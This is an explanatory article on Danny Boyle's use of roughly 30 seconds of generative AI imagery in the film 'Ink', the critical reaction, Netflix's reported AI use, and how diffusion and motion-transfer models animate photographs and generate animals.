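# Danny Boyle's use of AI in the film "Ink" and the backlash to it

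## What is "Ink", and how common was AI in film when it appeared?

In September 2026 the British director Danny Boyle confirmed that "Ink", his drama about Rupert Murdoch and the newspaper The Sun, contains about 30 seconds of AI imagery. The production used AI to animate a couple of old photographs and create some mice, according to *Danny Boyle Used AI for New Film 'Ink'* (Murphy, 2026), which draws on a video interview Boyle gave Vanity Fair at the Telluride Film Festival in Colorado. Commentators criticised Boyle for using AI, and part of an audience at the Toronto festival jeered.

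### The film

"Ink" tells how Murdoch and the editor Larry Lamb turned The Sun into Britain's best-selling tabloid. James Graham wrote the script from his own 2017 stage play. The story starts in 1969, when Murdoch, an Australian newspaper owner in his thirties, buys a paper that was close to folding. Under Lamb, the paper outgrew its competitors through sensation, gossip and scantily clad models, and in the play Lamb comes up with the idea of putting a topless model on page three, according to Film Stories' *Ink*. Guy Pearce plays Murdoch and Jack O'Connell plays Lamb. Claire Foy has the third lead, as Jules Davies, according to DiLillo (2026), *Ink Prints the Legend of Larry Lamb and Rupert Murdoch*, on Netflix's own site.

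Alberto Barbera, who directs the Venice Film Festival, called Lamb "unscrupulous" in a statement that Awards Radar's *Danny Boyle's Ink to Open the 2026 Venice Film Festival* (2026) reprinted, and said The Sun rose at the expense of its rival, the Mirror. The film itself is apparently fonder of its subjects. Hollywood Authentic wrote that it blames Murdoch and Lamb for much of today's media but admires them as underdogs, and that it shows "a nostalgic respect for the craft of physical media". At the film's press conference in Venice, Graham recalled that Murdoch came to see the play in London and enjoyed the sequence about hot metal printing, in which type is cast from molten metal. The film repeats that sequence. At the same press conference, three days before the news about the 30 seconds, Boyle warned that AI might replace journalists, Screen Daily reported.

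Period photographs are useful in a drama about real people and events. Before Boyle spoke about using AI, there was speculation that the film had used it to reanimate images of the Kray twins, London gangsters of the 1960s, and former prime minister Margaret Thatcher, according to The News International's *Danny Boyle explains how he embraced AI for ‘Ink’* (2026).

### Who made it and who sells it

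Studiocanal, a French film company, paid for the whole production. Screen Daily reported that Boyle produced it with Tessa Ross of the British company House Productions, Michael Ellenberg of the American company Media Res, and Tracey Seaward. The British Council's *Ink* (2026), an entry in its film database, also lists Decibel Films as a production company. Filming was under way in London by 14 November 2025, when the producers released a first picture of O'Connell as Lamb, published in The Future of the Force's *StudioCanal Reveals the First Look at Jack O'Connell in Danny Boyle's Ink* (2025).

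Netflix bought rights to the film eight months later, as *Danny Boyle Thriller 'Ink' Lands at Netflix Ahead of Venice Debut* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported on 17 July 2026. *Netflix : acquisition des droits US et Amérique latine de "Ink"* (Svoboda, 2026) confirmed in the French trade press that the deal covered only the United States and Latin America. Studiocanal handles sales for the rest of the world and is releasing the film itself in Britain and Ireland, France, Germany, Poland, the Benelux countries, Australia and New Zealand. Lucky Red has the Italian rights.

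The film opened the Venice festival on 2 September 2026. It reaches selected US cinemas on 11 December 2026 and Netflix in the United States and Latin America on 8 January 2027. It also opens in British and Irish cinemas on 8 January, according to Prolific North's *StudioCanal confirms UK and Ireland release date* (2026).

Much of the coverage of the AI called "Ink" a Netflix film, which is reasonable for American viewers, since most of them will see it there. But distributing the film doesn't mean Netflix chose to use AI. When Netflix bought its share, another company had already financed the film and the shoot was long over. Netflix has guidance on generative AI for its producers, but it did not commission this production. It could still have influenced the use of AI, because effects work often continues for months after a shoot and a buyer can ask for changes. However, fewer than seven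 weeks passed between the reported purchase and the premiere, and Boyle described the photographs as something "we" did.

### One mouse, made three ways

The argument over "Ink" depends on the terms visual effects, computer-generated imagery and generative AI, which people often use loosely. The film's mice help to distinguish them, partly because Boyle has used several methods to put animals on screen. GamesRadar+'s *28 Days Later director Danny Boyle admits he used "about 30 seconds" of AI* (2026) quotes his account. He filmed real chimpanzees for the opening of "28 Days Later" (2002), and the animal rights group PETA wrote to tell him never to do it again. After that he tried to use computer-generated animals. He used AI for the mice in "Ink", which "run around the Sun newsroom".

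Suppose the script calls for a mouse that runs along the foot of a wall, stops beside a desk and sits up.

If the filmmakers use trained mice, a handler brings several to the set and the crew films until one does roughly the right thing. The audience sees something that happened in front of the camera. The director has limited control because a mouse may not sit up when needed, and someone has to look after the animals. If an artist later paints the handler's sleeve out of the frame, the shot contains a visual effect even though the mouse is real.

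To add a mouse to a scene with computer-generated imagery, or CGI, the crew first films an empty floor. Artists then sculpt a digital mouse, give it a skeleton so it can bend, cover it in fur and animate it running and pausing. They place digital lights to match the lamps in the newsroom. Software calculates how the mouse would look from the camera's position, and another artist lays the result over the filmed floor, adding a shadow so the mouse seems to stand on it. The work is slow, but people control each step. If the director wants the head to turn half a second later, an animator can make that change without altering anything else.

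With generative AI, someone types a description of the shot or supplies a still picture to start from, and the software produces a moving clip of a mouse. Its makers trained it on a large collection of existing video, from which it learned what mice look like and how they tend to move. Nobody builds a skeleton or positions a lamp. The user controls the result by rewording the description, changing the starting picture, generating more clips and picking the best one. Asking for the mouse to turn its head later may also change its tail, although newer tools allow finer control. Artists can then edit the chosen clip extensively, such as by cutting out the mouse and fitting it into the filmed newsroom.

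Visual effects (VFX) are images that people make or alter after filming, by hand or with software, and combine with what the camera recorded. CGI and generative AI are both methods of making them. A CGI mouse and an AI-generated mouse are both visual effects once an artist has put them on the newsroom floor. Boyle was therefore correct to classify AI as "part of the VFX toolbox", but that doesn't answer the critics, who object to the method because of whose work goes into the picture and whose work it replaces.

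### How far AI had spread by September 2026

By then, Netflix had been showing AI-generated footage for more than a year. Its 2025 Argentine science-fiction series "The Eternaut" includes a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. In July 2025, Netflix told investors that this was the first "final footage" made with generative AI in one of its original productions, meaning footage shown to audiences rather than sketches or tests. Dafinchi's *NFLX (2025 - Q2)*, a digest of Netflix's second-quarter results, repeats the claim that AI tools completed the sequence ten times faster, and at a cost "that wouldn't have been feasible otherwise".

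The "ten times" figure has been widely repeated, but it comes from the company itself, which presented it to investors as good news. If the series could not have afforded to make the collapse conventionally, then nobody timed both methods, and the figure compares a real job with an estimate. The estimate may be good, since effects supervisors price such work for a living, but one shot in one series is weak evidence for a general claim about speed.

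In March 2026 Netflix bought InterPositive, a company the actor Ben Affleck had founded four years earlier. Its AI software helps filmmakers adjust colours, apply visual effects and reframe shots. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) reported that the company had about a dozen employees and designed its tool for post-production, the stage after filming, rather than for creating a film from scratch. Netflix did not disclose the price, and Affleck joined Netflix as a senior adviser. Like InterPositive's tool, a lot of AI in film works on footage that a crew has already shot, and viewers would have little chance of noticing it.

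Articles about "Ink" and AI tend to cite Netflix's figure of roughly 300 titles. In its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated 16 July 2026, Netflix wrote, "In 2026, GenAI workflows have been used in roughly 300 of our titles". According to the letter, this work was most concentrated in post-production.

Each title counts once, however much or little AI went into it, and the letter sets no minimum. The letter describes the use of generative AI as running from concept and pre-visualisation (rough versions of scenes that help a crew plan the shoot) through to delivery. On that wording, a series whose designer generated a few ideas for a set could count the same as one with whole generated battles. Some of the 300 titles show AI imagery on screen, but how many is unknown. The letter also doesn't give the total number of titles Netflix worked on in the period, so nobody can turn the 300 into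 a percentage.

Netflix named three examples: "Glory" from India, "Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri" from Brazil and "The American Experiment" from the United States. It said that generative tools helped make enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots, which are wide views that show where a scene takes place. "The American Experiment" has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, according to TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* (2026). Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) added that the work cost half as much as usual. These comparisons are again Netflix's own, and the gains are much smaller than the tenfold gain on "The Eternaut", which suggests that the saving varies a lot with the job.

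Sung Q Lee, a senior production executive at Netflix, repeated the 300 figure at the Busan film festival in South Korea in October 2026. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026) reported that the titles had appeared over "the past few years", whereas the shareholder letter dates the work to 2026 alone. The letter is the better source because it is the company's formal statement to investors. Lee added that the tools are used in pre-visualisation, production design, plans for dressing sets, editing and visual effects. Much of this work does not appear directly on screen. Lee did not list the titles.

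Other filmmakers were going further than Netflix's examples. On the same stage in Busan, the Korean director Kang Yun-sung said AI had cut the financing needed for a forthcoming film, "The Gulf of Aden", by around 40 percent, partly by shortening the shoot. Kang had also worked on "Run to the West" (2025), promoted as Korea's first fully AI-assisted feature. According to The A.V. Club, it failed with critics and ticket buyers. In Hollywood, GamesRadar+ ran headlines about a fully AI film by the director of "District 9" and about Andy Serkis, who said AI did some of the digital work of making actors look younger in "The Hunt for Gollum".

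"Ink" used very little AI by comparison. It has 30 seconds of AI footage, while "The American Experiment" has about 34 times that amount of AI-enhanced footage. The comparison is rough because enhancing a shot can mean anything from filling out a crowd to replacing most of the picture. "Ink" is probably not among the 300 titles Netflix counted, because Netflix published that count on 16 July 2026, a day before the first reports that it had bought the film.

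## What did Danny Boyle say about the AI in the film?

In Venice on 2 September 2026, Boyle warned about the dangers of AI. His interview about using it in "Ink" became public three days later. Some reports of the interview added details that aren't in his quotes.

### The warning in Venice

At a press conference on the day "Ink" opened the festival, someone asked Boyle whether the printed press would survive the growth of AI and digital media, according to Soap Central's *Danny Boyle warns AI could replace journalists*. Boyle called journalism "one of the great uprights of any civilisation", Screen Daily reported, because society needs people who speak truth to power. He said technology companies would be able to offer an AI journalist that was cheaper and more efficient than a person, but wondered whether it would ever speak truth to the companies that created it.

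He then said that teachers also hold society up and that AI could replace them too. "It's insane what we're doing," he said. He asked what had become of "the village that we all need", a place with room for people who tell unpopular truths. He hoped "Ink" would make audiences think about where this was heading.

Boyle worried about losing journalists mainly because they are a check on powerful companies, and about losing teachers because they hold a community together, whether or not they challenge anyone. This difference is relevant to the charge that he contradicted himself a few days later.

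Screen Daily's report of the press conference does not mention any AI in the film. Boyle was asked about newspapers, so he wasn't dodging a question about AI in the film. But he warned about AI a few hours before an audience watched the film, which used it.

### Who spotted the AI first?

In *Danny Boyle przyznał się do użycia AI w swoim najnowszym filmie* ("Danny Boyle admitted using AI in his latest film"), Piwoński (2026) wrote that the trailer prompted online speculation about an AI-made Margaret Thatcher before the premiere, and that the speculation grew after the Venice screenings.

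The film magazine Little White Lies seems to have published the earliest review to mention AI, on 2 September, the day of the premiere. The review complained of "a jarring AI-generated Margaret Thatcher", who appears just before a flash-forward to a late conversation between Murdoch and Lamb. It says she is AI-generated without giving evidence. The critic may have judged this by eye or from the credits.

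The evidence about the Kray twins is thinner. Dark Horizons' *Boyle Confirms AI Maggie Thatcher In "Ink"* said that some reviews had pointed to scenes that seemed to reanimate old images of the Krays and Thatcher, but did not name those reviews. *Danny Boyle confirms AI use in Ink*, a short item on a British film news site, also mentioned earlier speculation about the Krays and Thatcher. Little White Lies names only Thatcher. Such news items often borrow from each other, so the fact that several name the Krays doesn't mean several people spotted them.

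Telling AI shots from real footage by eye is also harder in this film than in most. The New York Times' *In Danny Boyle's Ink, tabloid scandals sell and the public is buying* described "energetic bits of grainy archival footage", and The Film Verdict mentioned snippets of old newsreel and said the newly shot material is deliberately grainy too. A famous face that moves on screen could therefore come from a real newsreel or from an animated photograph. Viewers will tend to notice the AI shots that look odd and miss any that look right, and they may also blame AI for real footage that looks strange.

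The film's credits are better evidence of AI use than how the film looks. GamesRadar+ reported on 7 September that the credits disclose the use of generative AI, and that this had caused a stir after the Venice and Telluride premieres. It did not quote the credit, which might name the software and the shots or be a single general sentence.

If the festival copies carried that credit, as GamesRadar+ implies, the production had told audiences about the AI before Boyle said anything. In that case, he was confirming its use and adding a figure, and the several headlines that said he "admitted" it were inaccurate in suggesting that he had been hiding it. Few people read credits to the end, though, and most of the public learned about the AI from the interview.

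### The answer to Vanity Fair

Vanity Fair posted its Telluride interview with Boyle on X. Murphy reported on it on the afternoon of 5 September, and other outlets followed over the next two days. Together they quoted most of what Boyle said about AI.

Boyle's figure of about 30 seconds of AI in the film was an estimate he gave in conversation. He gave the same figure later that month at a Q&A in Toronto, according to *Ink Review (TIFF 2026)* (Zee, 2026).

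**The photographs.** In Murphy's transcription, Boyle said the 30 seconds is "where we animate a couple of old photographs". He then said "you'll have seen online", and the transcriptions differ on what that refers to. GamesRadar+ put a full stop after "online", which makes it sound as if the photographs themselves are well known on the internet. Murphy ran the sentence on, so the phrase refers to the technique of bringing old photographs to life. Murphy's version fits better with Boyle's next remark, "that's the kind of way we use it", which is about the technique. If Murphy is right, the phrase doesn't help identify which photographs the production used.

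Boyle mentioned the mice as an afterthought, saying "Oh, and there's some mice". He had already given the 30-second figure and tied it to the photographs, so it is unclear whether the figure includes the mice. If it doesn't, two animated photographs would have to fill about 15 seconds each, which is long for a film that The New York Times described as snappy and chaotic. The figure may well cover the mice too, or "a couple" may have meant more than two photographs.

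Boyle explained the AI-generated mice by recalling PETA's complaint about the chimpanzees in "28 Days Later", after which he had turned to CGI animals. The complaint is a good reason not to use live mice on a newsroom set, but it doesn't explain why he chose AI over CGI, which would have satisfied PETA equally well. His only stated reason for preferring AI to CGI was that it is "very, very good at creating animals".

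Boyle called AI "a very useful tool", provided that filmmakers use it respectfully and pay actors if they replace them with "some kind of AI embodiments". He did not explain what respectful use involves. It could mean respect for the people in the photographs, the people who might otherwise have made the images, or the audience. He stated the condition about pay as a general rule and did not say that it had applied to anyone in "Ink".

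He took a stricter position in mid-September. *Danny Boyle 'very responsible' about use of AI*, from the same film news site, reported that he would never use the technology in place of an actor. His earlier statement allowed this with payment, but the two are compatible, since a director can consider a practice acceptable and still choose to avoid it.

"It doesn't really matter what I think about AI," Boyle said, in the version Dark Horizons quoted. "It matters what 20-year-olds think about it." He didn't say what he believed they think, and he went on to give his own opinion. A generous reading is that people starting their careers will live with AI the longest and should have the most say in how filmmakers use it. The remark also made it easier for him to avoid defending his own decision.

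### Did he confirm Thatcher?

In the answer that Murphy, GamesRadar+ and Dark Horizons quoted, Boyle confirmed that the film animates old photographs, but he named nobody. Dark Horizons' headline said he had confirmed an AI Thatcher, and Piwoński wrote that he had explained that the photographs included pictures of Thatcher and the Kray twins. Both added the names from speculation already circulating. Boyle may have said more in parts of the interview that were not quoted, but none of these writers quotes him naming anyone.

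The guess about Thatcher is still probably correct. A critic who had seen the whole film identified her as AI-generated, and three days later Boyle confirmed that the film contained AI imagery that could include her. He mentioned only photographs and mice, so if that list is complete and the critic was right, the shot of Thatcher must be one of the animated photographs. The Krays may also be AI-generated, but nobody has tied that claim to a particular critic or scene.

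Boyle confirmed using AI to animate old photographs, while at least one reviewer identified Thatcher in them. The distinction matters because some objections to the film depend on who is in the pictures. Thatcher died in 2013 and both Kray twins died earlier, so none of them could agree to it. Animating a photograph of an unknown crowd in Fleet Street would be much less of a problem.

### How much is 30 seconds?

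At the usual 24 frames a second, 30 seconds is 720 frames. The Venice festival's page lists "Ink" at 116 minutes, so 30 seconds is about 0.43 percent of the film.

If Boyle's estimate of 30 seconds is roughly right, less than 1 percent of the film contains AI imagery. The share would be 0.29 percent if the true figure were 20 seconds and 0.57 percent if it were 40. If the 30 seconds covers only the photographs and the mice are on screen for another 30, the share would be 0.86 percent. Nobody outside the production appears to have checked Boyle's figure, which would be difficult without a list of the shots.

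However, running time is a crude measure because it ignores how much of the frame is generated. A mouse by the skirting board may take up a tiny part of an otherwise real shot, while an animated photograph may fill the screen. A second of each counts equally, but the photograph contains far more generated imagery and will probably get much more of the audience's attention.

The timing of those seconds also matters. Little White Lies reports that Thatcher appears just as the film jumps forward in time towards its ending. The Film Verdict noted that Graham's play foreshadowed The Sun's move to the political right under her government, so her appearance at that point is relevant to the story. Viewers can remember a few seconds like that for longer than several minutes of generated background.

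Boyle's "30 seconds" covers only what ended up on screen. It leaves out any clips that the production generated and threw away. It also leaves out any use of AI in planning, design or editing, which Netflix includes when it counts its own titles, though there's no sign that "Ink" used AI in those ways.

### What Boyle and the production left out

The production does not appear to have named the AI software or the company that made the shots. The Venice festival's page credits the visual effects to Jake Green and Sean Power but names no effects company or AI tool. It doesn't list who worked on which shots, so the credit doesn't show that either of them made the AI imagery.

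Knowing the tool would help answer several of the critics' questions, including whose work may have been used to generate the photographs and the mice, because companies train their software on different material and with different permissions. Knowing the company would help show how much human labour went into the shots. Effects artists use generative tools too, so an artist could have spent days correcting a mouse that began as an AI clip, or someone could have typed a description and accepted an early result.

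Boyle has not explained why he preferred AI to conventional effects, beyond saying that it is good at animals. GamesRadar+ noted that Vanity Fair doesn't seem to have pressed him on why he couldn't hire effects artists. Money may have been a reason, since Soap Central quoted him saying that he made the film "with not a lot of money". But he did not connect the budget with the AI, and because the AI footage lasts only 30 seconds, the saving may have been small compared with the cost of the whole film. He may also have liked the look of the animated photographs, or the effects team may have suggested the method. The available quotations don't confirm any of these explanations.

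### Is Boyle being inconsistent?

Dark Horizons and *Danny Boyle confirms AI use in Ink* both set the Venice warning beside the news about the film. Dark Horizons linked the two with "That said". The pairing implies that Boyle had himself done what he criticized. On Wednesday he said that what people were doing with AI was insane, and by Saturday his own use of it was public.

In his defence, the warning was about particular jobs. A newspaper reporter can embarrass a powerful company, but an AI reporter that the company built and owns might not. That risk doesn't arise when software makes a mouse run across a floor. Similarly, someone can oppose using AI to sentence criminals and still use it to remove background noise from a recording without being accused of hypocrisy.

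Boyle's statements in Venice and in the interview are consistent. He considers AI acceptable as a tool if people use it respectfully and pay the actors it replaces, but dangerous when it takes over work that a society needs independent people to do. His warning in Venice did not call for everyone to stop using AI, and in the interview he attached conditions to its use. The production seems to have disclosed the AI in the credits, and Boyle gave a straight answer about how much was used. He would look much worse if he had denied using AI after giving that warning.

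The case against Boyle starts with his worry about teachers, which was that a cheaper machine could push out people who matter to a community, whether or not they challenge the powerful. That worry applies to many more jobs than journalism. It's hard to see why it would exclude visual effects artists, since a software company can undercut them in much the same way as it can undercut reporters. Yet when Boyle listed his conditions for using AI in films, the only workers he mentioned were actors.

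Boyle's warning was also about "the tech giants and their AI". Without the name of the tool, nobody can tell whether the software behind the photographs came from one of those companies, which would mean the production was giving business to the industry he had just criticised. This part of the charge is much weaker if the software came from a small effects firm running its own system.

The animated photographs are more awkward for Boyle than the mice, because he spoke in Venice about the need for truth tellers and the photographs show real people making movements that no camera recorded. Some viewers could take them for real footage, since the film also contains newsreel. But audiences know that "Ink" is a drama in which actors speak invented lines as Murdoch and Lamb. A newspaper that printed the same animated picture as news would be deceiving its readers in a way that a drama isn't.

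Boyle's remarks in the two places don't contradict each other, so the charge, taken literally, fails. But the critics have a point about where he drew the line. Someone who thinks it insane to replace teachers should explain why effects work is different. Boyle could reply that 30 seconds of imagery replaced nobody, whereas an AI teacher would replace a person altogether. That might be a fair answer for this film, but it would be harder to give if most productions did the same, because many small jobs can add up to someone's living. Boyle did not make this argument in the remarks that Screen Daily, Murphy, GamesRadar+ and Dark Horizons quoted.

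## How can software make an old photograph move?

Neither Boyle nor the production appears to have named the software behind the AI shots in "Ink", so it isn't known exactly how the film's photographs were animated. Boyle said, according to Murphy's transcription, that audiences will have seen the technique online, but several methods produce such clips. In 2026 an effects team could animate a photograph by hand, copy a filmed person's movements onto it, or use an image-to-video model, which generates a moving clip that starts from a single still picture.

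### Animating a photograph by hand

Filmmakers could make photographs seem to move long before AI. With a picture of a politician in front of a building, for example, an artist cuts out the politician, paints in the wall behind the figure, and places the two layers at different distances in 3D software. When a virtual camera slides sideways, the nearer layer moves further across the frame, and viewers see that difference as depth. A figure 2 metres from the camera shifts five times as far as a wall 10 metres away. "The Kid Stays in the Picture", a 2002 documentary about the film producer Robert Evans, used this technique heavily.

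An artist can animate a photograph by putting an arm on its own layer and rotating it at the shoulder, or by bending parts of the picture. But a face animated this way soon looks like rubber, because the skin slides about while the skull underneath stays where it was.

A CGI head solves that problem but costs much more. Artists build it much as they would a CGI mouse, but they work from as many photographs of the person as they can find, and they can copy an actor's performance instead of animating the face by hand. A convincing head can take a team weeks. Someone also has to decide everything the photograph leaves open, such as the shape of the teeth, but can look at other pictures of the person first.

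### Copying movement from a filmed person

Motion transfer takes a person's appearance from a photograph and the movement from a video of someone else, which researchers call the driving video. *First Order Motion Model for Image Animation* (Siarohin, Lathuilière and colleagues, 2020) described an influential version. Earlier software could animate faces realistically but relied on a 3D model of a face, while this method needed only a large collection of videos of the same kind of subject, such as faces or human bodies. Newer methods have overtaken it, but it shows clearly which parts of an animated photograph come from the photograph.

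During training, the software takes two frames from the same video and rebuilds one by moving parts of the other. The training program compares the result with the real frame and adjusts the network to reduce the error, so nobody has to label the eyes or the mouth. After many videos, the network learns a set of key points, positions it can find in any face that together describe how the face has moved.

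The network also estimates how the picture around each key point stretches, turns or slants. Suppose a key point sits at the corner of the mouth, and the person in the driving video smiles, widening that area by half. A freckle 4 pixels to the right of the key point should end up 6 pixels to the right. Monkey-Net, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, tracked only where the key points went, so it would have left the freckle 4 pixels away and moved the mouth without widening it. Mathematicians call a description that includes the stretching "first-order", which is where the newer method gets its name.

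The software then combines these local movements into a map of the whole frame. For each position in the new frame, the map gives the place in the photograph to copy from. The software uses this map to warp the photograph into a new pose. Some parts of the new frame have no source in the photograph, such as an ear that may come into view when the head turns. The network therefore also produces a mask, with values from 0 to 1, that separates the areas it can fill by warping from those it has to invent from their surroundings.

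The genealogy company MyHeritage popularized this sort of animation in 2021 with Deep Nostalgia, a service that made the faces in family photographs blink, smile and turn. It used a small set of recorded gestures, so two unrelated people could move in exactly the same way.

A film production could have an actor study newsreels of a politician and perform the driving video, which would give the director much more control than a stock gesture. But the movement would still be the actor's, and the software would have to invent more of the picture the further the head turned from its position in the photograph.

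### Generating a clip from noise

Image-to-video models don't need a driving video. Most published designs use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove random noise from pictures or video, then generates new material starting from noise alone.

The first step is compression. One network, the encoder, turns a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, and another, the decoder, turns the grid back into video. The diffusion takes place on the grid.

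Next, the training program adds noise to the compressed clips. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used this formula for still pictures:

xₜ = √(aₜ) x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) e

- x₀ is the clean data, which in a video model is the compressed clip.
- e is random noise of the same size as the clip. Each value comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance, or spread, of 1.
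- t is the step number. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, from almost clean to almost pure noise.
- aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t rises and sets how much of the clean data survives. Their paper writes it as an alpha with a bar over it.
- xₜ is the noisy result.

The square roots keep the overall spread steady. If the clean data also has a variance of 1, the mixture's variance is aₜ + (1 − aₜ), which is always 1.

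For example, a number in the compressed clip might be 0.6, and the noise for that position might be −1. At a step where aₜ is 0.64, the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−1), or −0.12. With the settings that Ho and colleagues chose, the multiplier on the clean data falls to about 0.006 by step 1,000, so almost nothing of the clip remains. The formula also saves training time because, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, the program can jump straight to any step without adding noise little by little.

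The network then receives the noisy clip and the step number, and predicts the noise. In the example, the correct noise value for that position is −1. With that value, the formula can be reversed to recover the clean value, (−0.12 + 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.6. The training program measures how far the prediction was from the real noise, adjusts the network slightly, and repeats this with other clips and steps. To predict well, the network has to learn patterns in real video that help it separate the picture from the noise, such as how cloth folds or how a head turns.

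To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the software removes part of it, and the process repeats until a clean clip is left. Ho and colleagues' method took 1,000 steps. *FSVideo* (2026), a paper on an image-to-video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives 50 steps as the default for Alibaba's widely used Wan 2.1 model. It also notes that faster commercial versions often take four to eight. Different starting noise produces a different clip, so users can try the same photograph several times.

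Wan and FSVideo follow the same principle but replace the 2020 formula with a simpler mixture, (1 − s) x₀ + s e, where s rises from 0 to 1. Their networks predict the difference between the noise and the clean clip instead of the noise alone.

To tie the result to a particular photograph, the software usually gives the network a reference clip and a mask along with the noisy clip, according to *FSVideo*. The reference clip has the compressed photograph as its first frame and zeros everywhere else. The mask is 1 for the first frame and 0 for the rest, which tells the network to treat the first frame as given. In training, the first frame comes from a real video, so the network learns how videos tend to continue from a given start. The user can also type a description of the movement. *Autoregressive View Model* (November 2026) still builds on an image-to-video model and combines noise, reference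 and mask in the same way.

ByteDance's team started from a picture partly because it already shows what everything looks like, so the network mainly has to produce the movement. They list "photo reenactment and visual effects" among the uses. Their decoder also uses the original photograph again when it turns the finished grid into video, which helps restore detail.

The photograph supplies the face, the clothes and the light, but the movement comes from patterns in other people's videos. *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's paper on its model, reports training it on billions of images and videos.

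### A five-second clip in numbers

A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. At 1920 by 1080 pixels per frame, the clip has 248,832,000 pixel positions. If the encoder divides the height and width by 8 and the number of frames by 4, the resulting grid is 240 by 135 by 30. That is 972,000 positions, or one for every 256 in the original.

The amount of data shrinks by less than that because *Wan* stores 16 numbers at each compressed position, while a pixel has only three colour values. The total falls from about 746 million numbers to about 15.6 million, a 48-fold reduction.

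Real models handle the first frame slightly differently. Wan's encoder shrinks its height and width but doesn't merge it with later frames, so the photograph gets its own slice of the grid. A five-second clip would then have 121 frames, the length ByteDance used in training, and the grid would have 31 slices and 1,004,400 positions. *GRACE* (2026) gives 8 in space and 4 in time as the common compression ratios, but the version of Tencent's HunyuanVideo in *FrameForge* (2026) shrinks height and width by a factor of 16, and FSVideo shrinks them by a factor of 64.

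Compression matters because the network compares parts of the clip with each other, including parts that are seconds apart. These comparisons help a jacket look the same throughout the clip. Wan first joins neighbouring positions into groups of four, so the 972,000 positions become 243,000 groups. That makes about 59 billion pairs, which the network compares in each of its many layers at every step. Without compression, the same grouping would produce 65,536 times as many pairs.

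Even with compression, long clips at cinema quality take a lot of computing power. Alibaba trained Wan on five-second clips at up to 720p, well below the resolution in the example. ByteDance trained its main network on even smaller pictures and added a second network to enlarge the results. Some newer tools make longer clips, but if the production of "Ink" used a tool limited to five seconds, Boyle's 30 seconds would have needed at least six clips.

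### Why a familiar face can look wrong

When a photograph leaves something out, the model fills the gap with whatever was typical in its training videos. A portrait with a closed mouth doesn't show the teeth, and a head turned to one side can hide an ear. A still picture also shows very little of how a person moves, such as how often they blink or how they tilt their head while listening.

That usually works for a stranger's face, since viewers don't know what the real teeth looked like. It is much riskier with Margaret Thatcher, the suspected subject of one shot in "Ink". Many British viewers have seen hours of her on television and might notice the wrong smile even if each frame would pass as a photograph.

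*One Shot, Any View* (2026), on software that redraws filmed scenes from new angles, describes a similar gap. If the camera filmed a performer only from behind, a separate portrait can guide the shape of the face, but the model has to infer the expression at each moment. The result can look natural and still differ from what a camera in front would have recorded. With an old photograph, there is usually no footage from a second camera to check the result against.

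The likeness can also fade during the clip, although the first frame contains it in full. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that faces drift towards an "average face", especially when the face is small and the movement large. The paper attributes the drift to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the network cleans up noisy versions of real clips, but in use it works from its own earlier output, so small mistakes can build up.

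To reduce the drift, they gave three models extra training, using face recognition software to reward clips whose faces matched those in real videos. On 600 test scenes with small faces, similarity to the input picture rose by 20 to 46 percent, depending on the model. Such large gains suggest that the standard models had been losing much of the likeness. However, a recognition program's score isn't the same as a viewer's judgement, and the researchers assumed that people are highly sensitive to changes in a face.

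The grid helps explain why small faces come out badly. Shen and colleagues trained on faces no larger than 100 by 100 pixels. Compression by a factor of 8 leaves a face that size about 12 positions wide, and an eye may cover only two or three. Compression can damage the image before the model generates anything. When Alibaba's team compared encoders by compressing and restoring real videos, some rival systems blurred or distorted the lips.

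Other researchers have reported similar faults. *AnyID* (2026) found that several models, given a single picture of a face, lost the likeness when the head turned or the expression changed. *Identity-Consistent Video Generation under Large Facial-Angle Variations* (2026) found jawlines and eyebrows that changed between frames. Both papers promote their own software, which gives the researchers a reason to pick examples in which rivals do badly. But different teams keep finding the same weaknesses, so the examples are probably not flukes.

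A model can also copy the photograph too closely. Shen and colleagues describe a "copy-paste" fault, in which the person keeps the expression from the first frame throughout. Keeping the face nearly still is a simple way to preserve a likeness, but it defeats the purpose of animating the photograph.

More pictures of a person help the software preserve their likeness. In *Slot-ID* (2026), a short reference video preserved a person's identity better than a single image did, and *HarmoView* (2026) notes that commercial developers have begun to let their models use several views of the same person. An effects team would have had plenty of material on Thatcher, though it isn't known whether the team on "Ink" used any. Extra pictures can show the teeth and ear that one photograph hides, and newsreels can show how she usually moved. But they can't show what she did just after a photograph was taken,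 so even good software has to invent that movement. Whether a drama should do so is an ethical question.

One reviewer found the film's Thatcher jarring. Any of these faults could have caused that reaction, as could the editing or the surprise of seeing her.

### Why mice are easier

Dark Horizons quoted Boyle as saying, when he mentioned the mice, that AI is "very good for animals". His claim is plausible for mice running around a newsroom, for reasons that have as much to do with the audience as with the software.

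Viewers don't know these particular mice, so if a mouse's ears change shape slightly between frames, they have no real animal to compare it with. The tendency to fall back on typical features, which spoils a famous face, does no harm here because the scene needs only a typical mouse.

Speed also hides mistakes. A film camera running at 24 frames a second usually exposes each frame for about 1/48 of a second. A mouse running at 1.5 metres a second covers about 3 centimetres in that time, more than a third of its body length, so even a real mouse would be blurred. It may also cross the frame in a second or two, so few errors can build up before it is gone and viewers have little time to study them.

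Small size is less of an advantage for the software. A mouse 80 pixels long covers only about 10 positions in the compressed grid, and its legs may be thinner than one position, so the model can easily merge two legs or lose the tail behind a desk. Viewers are less likely to notice these errors than errors in a mouth. A slow close-up of a mouse washing its whiskers would be a much harder test, and so would several mice running across each other's paths.

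The mouse also has to look as if it is really in the room. A team could give an image-to-video model a frame of the filmed newsroom with a mouse added, but the model would redraw the whole picture, including the actors and the furniture. To avoid this, an artist could keep the original footage and take only the mouse and its shadow from the generated clip.

### What an artist does with the clip

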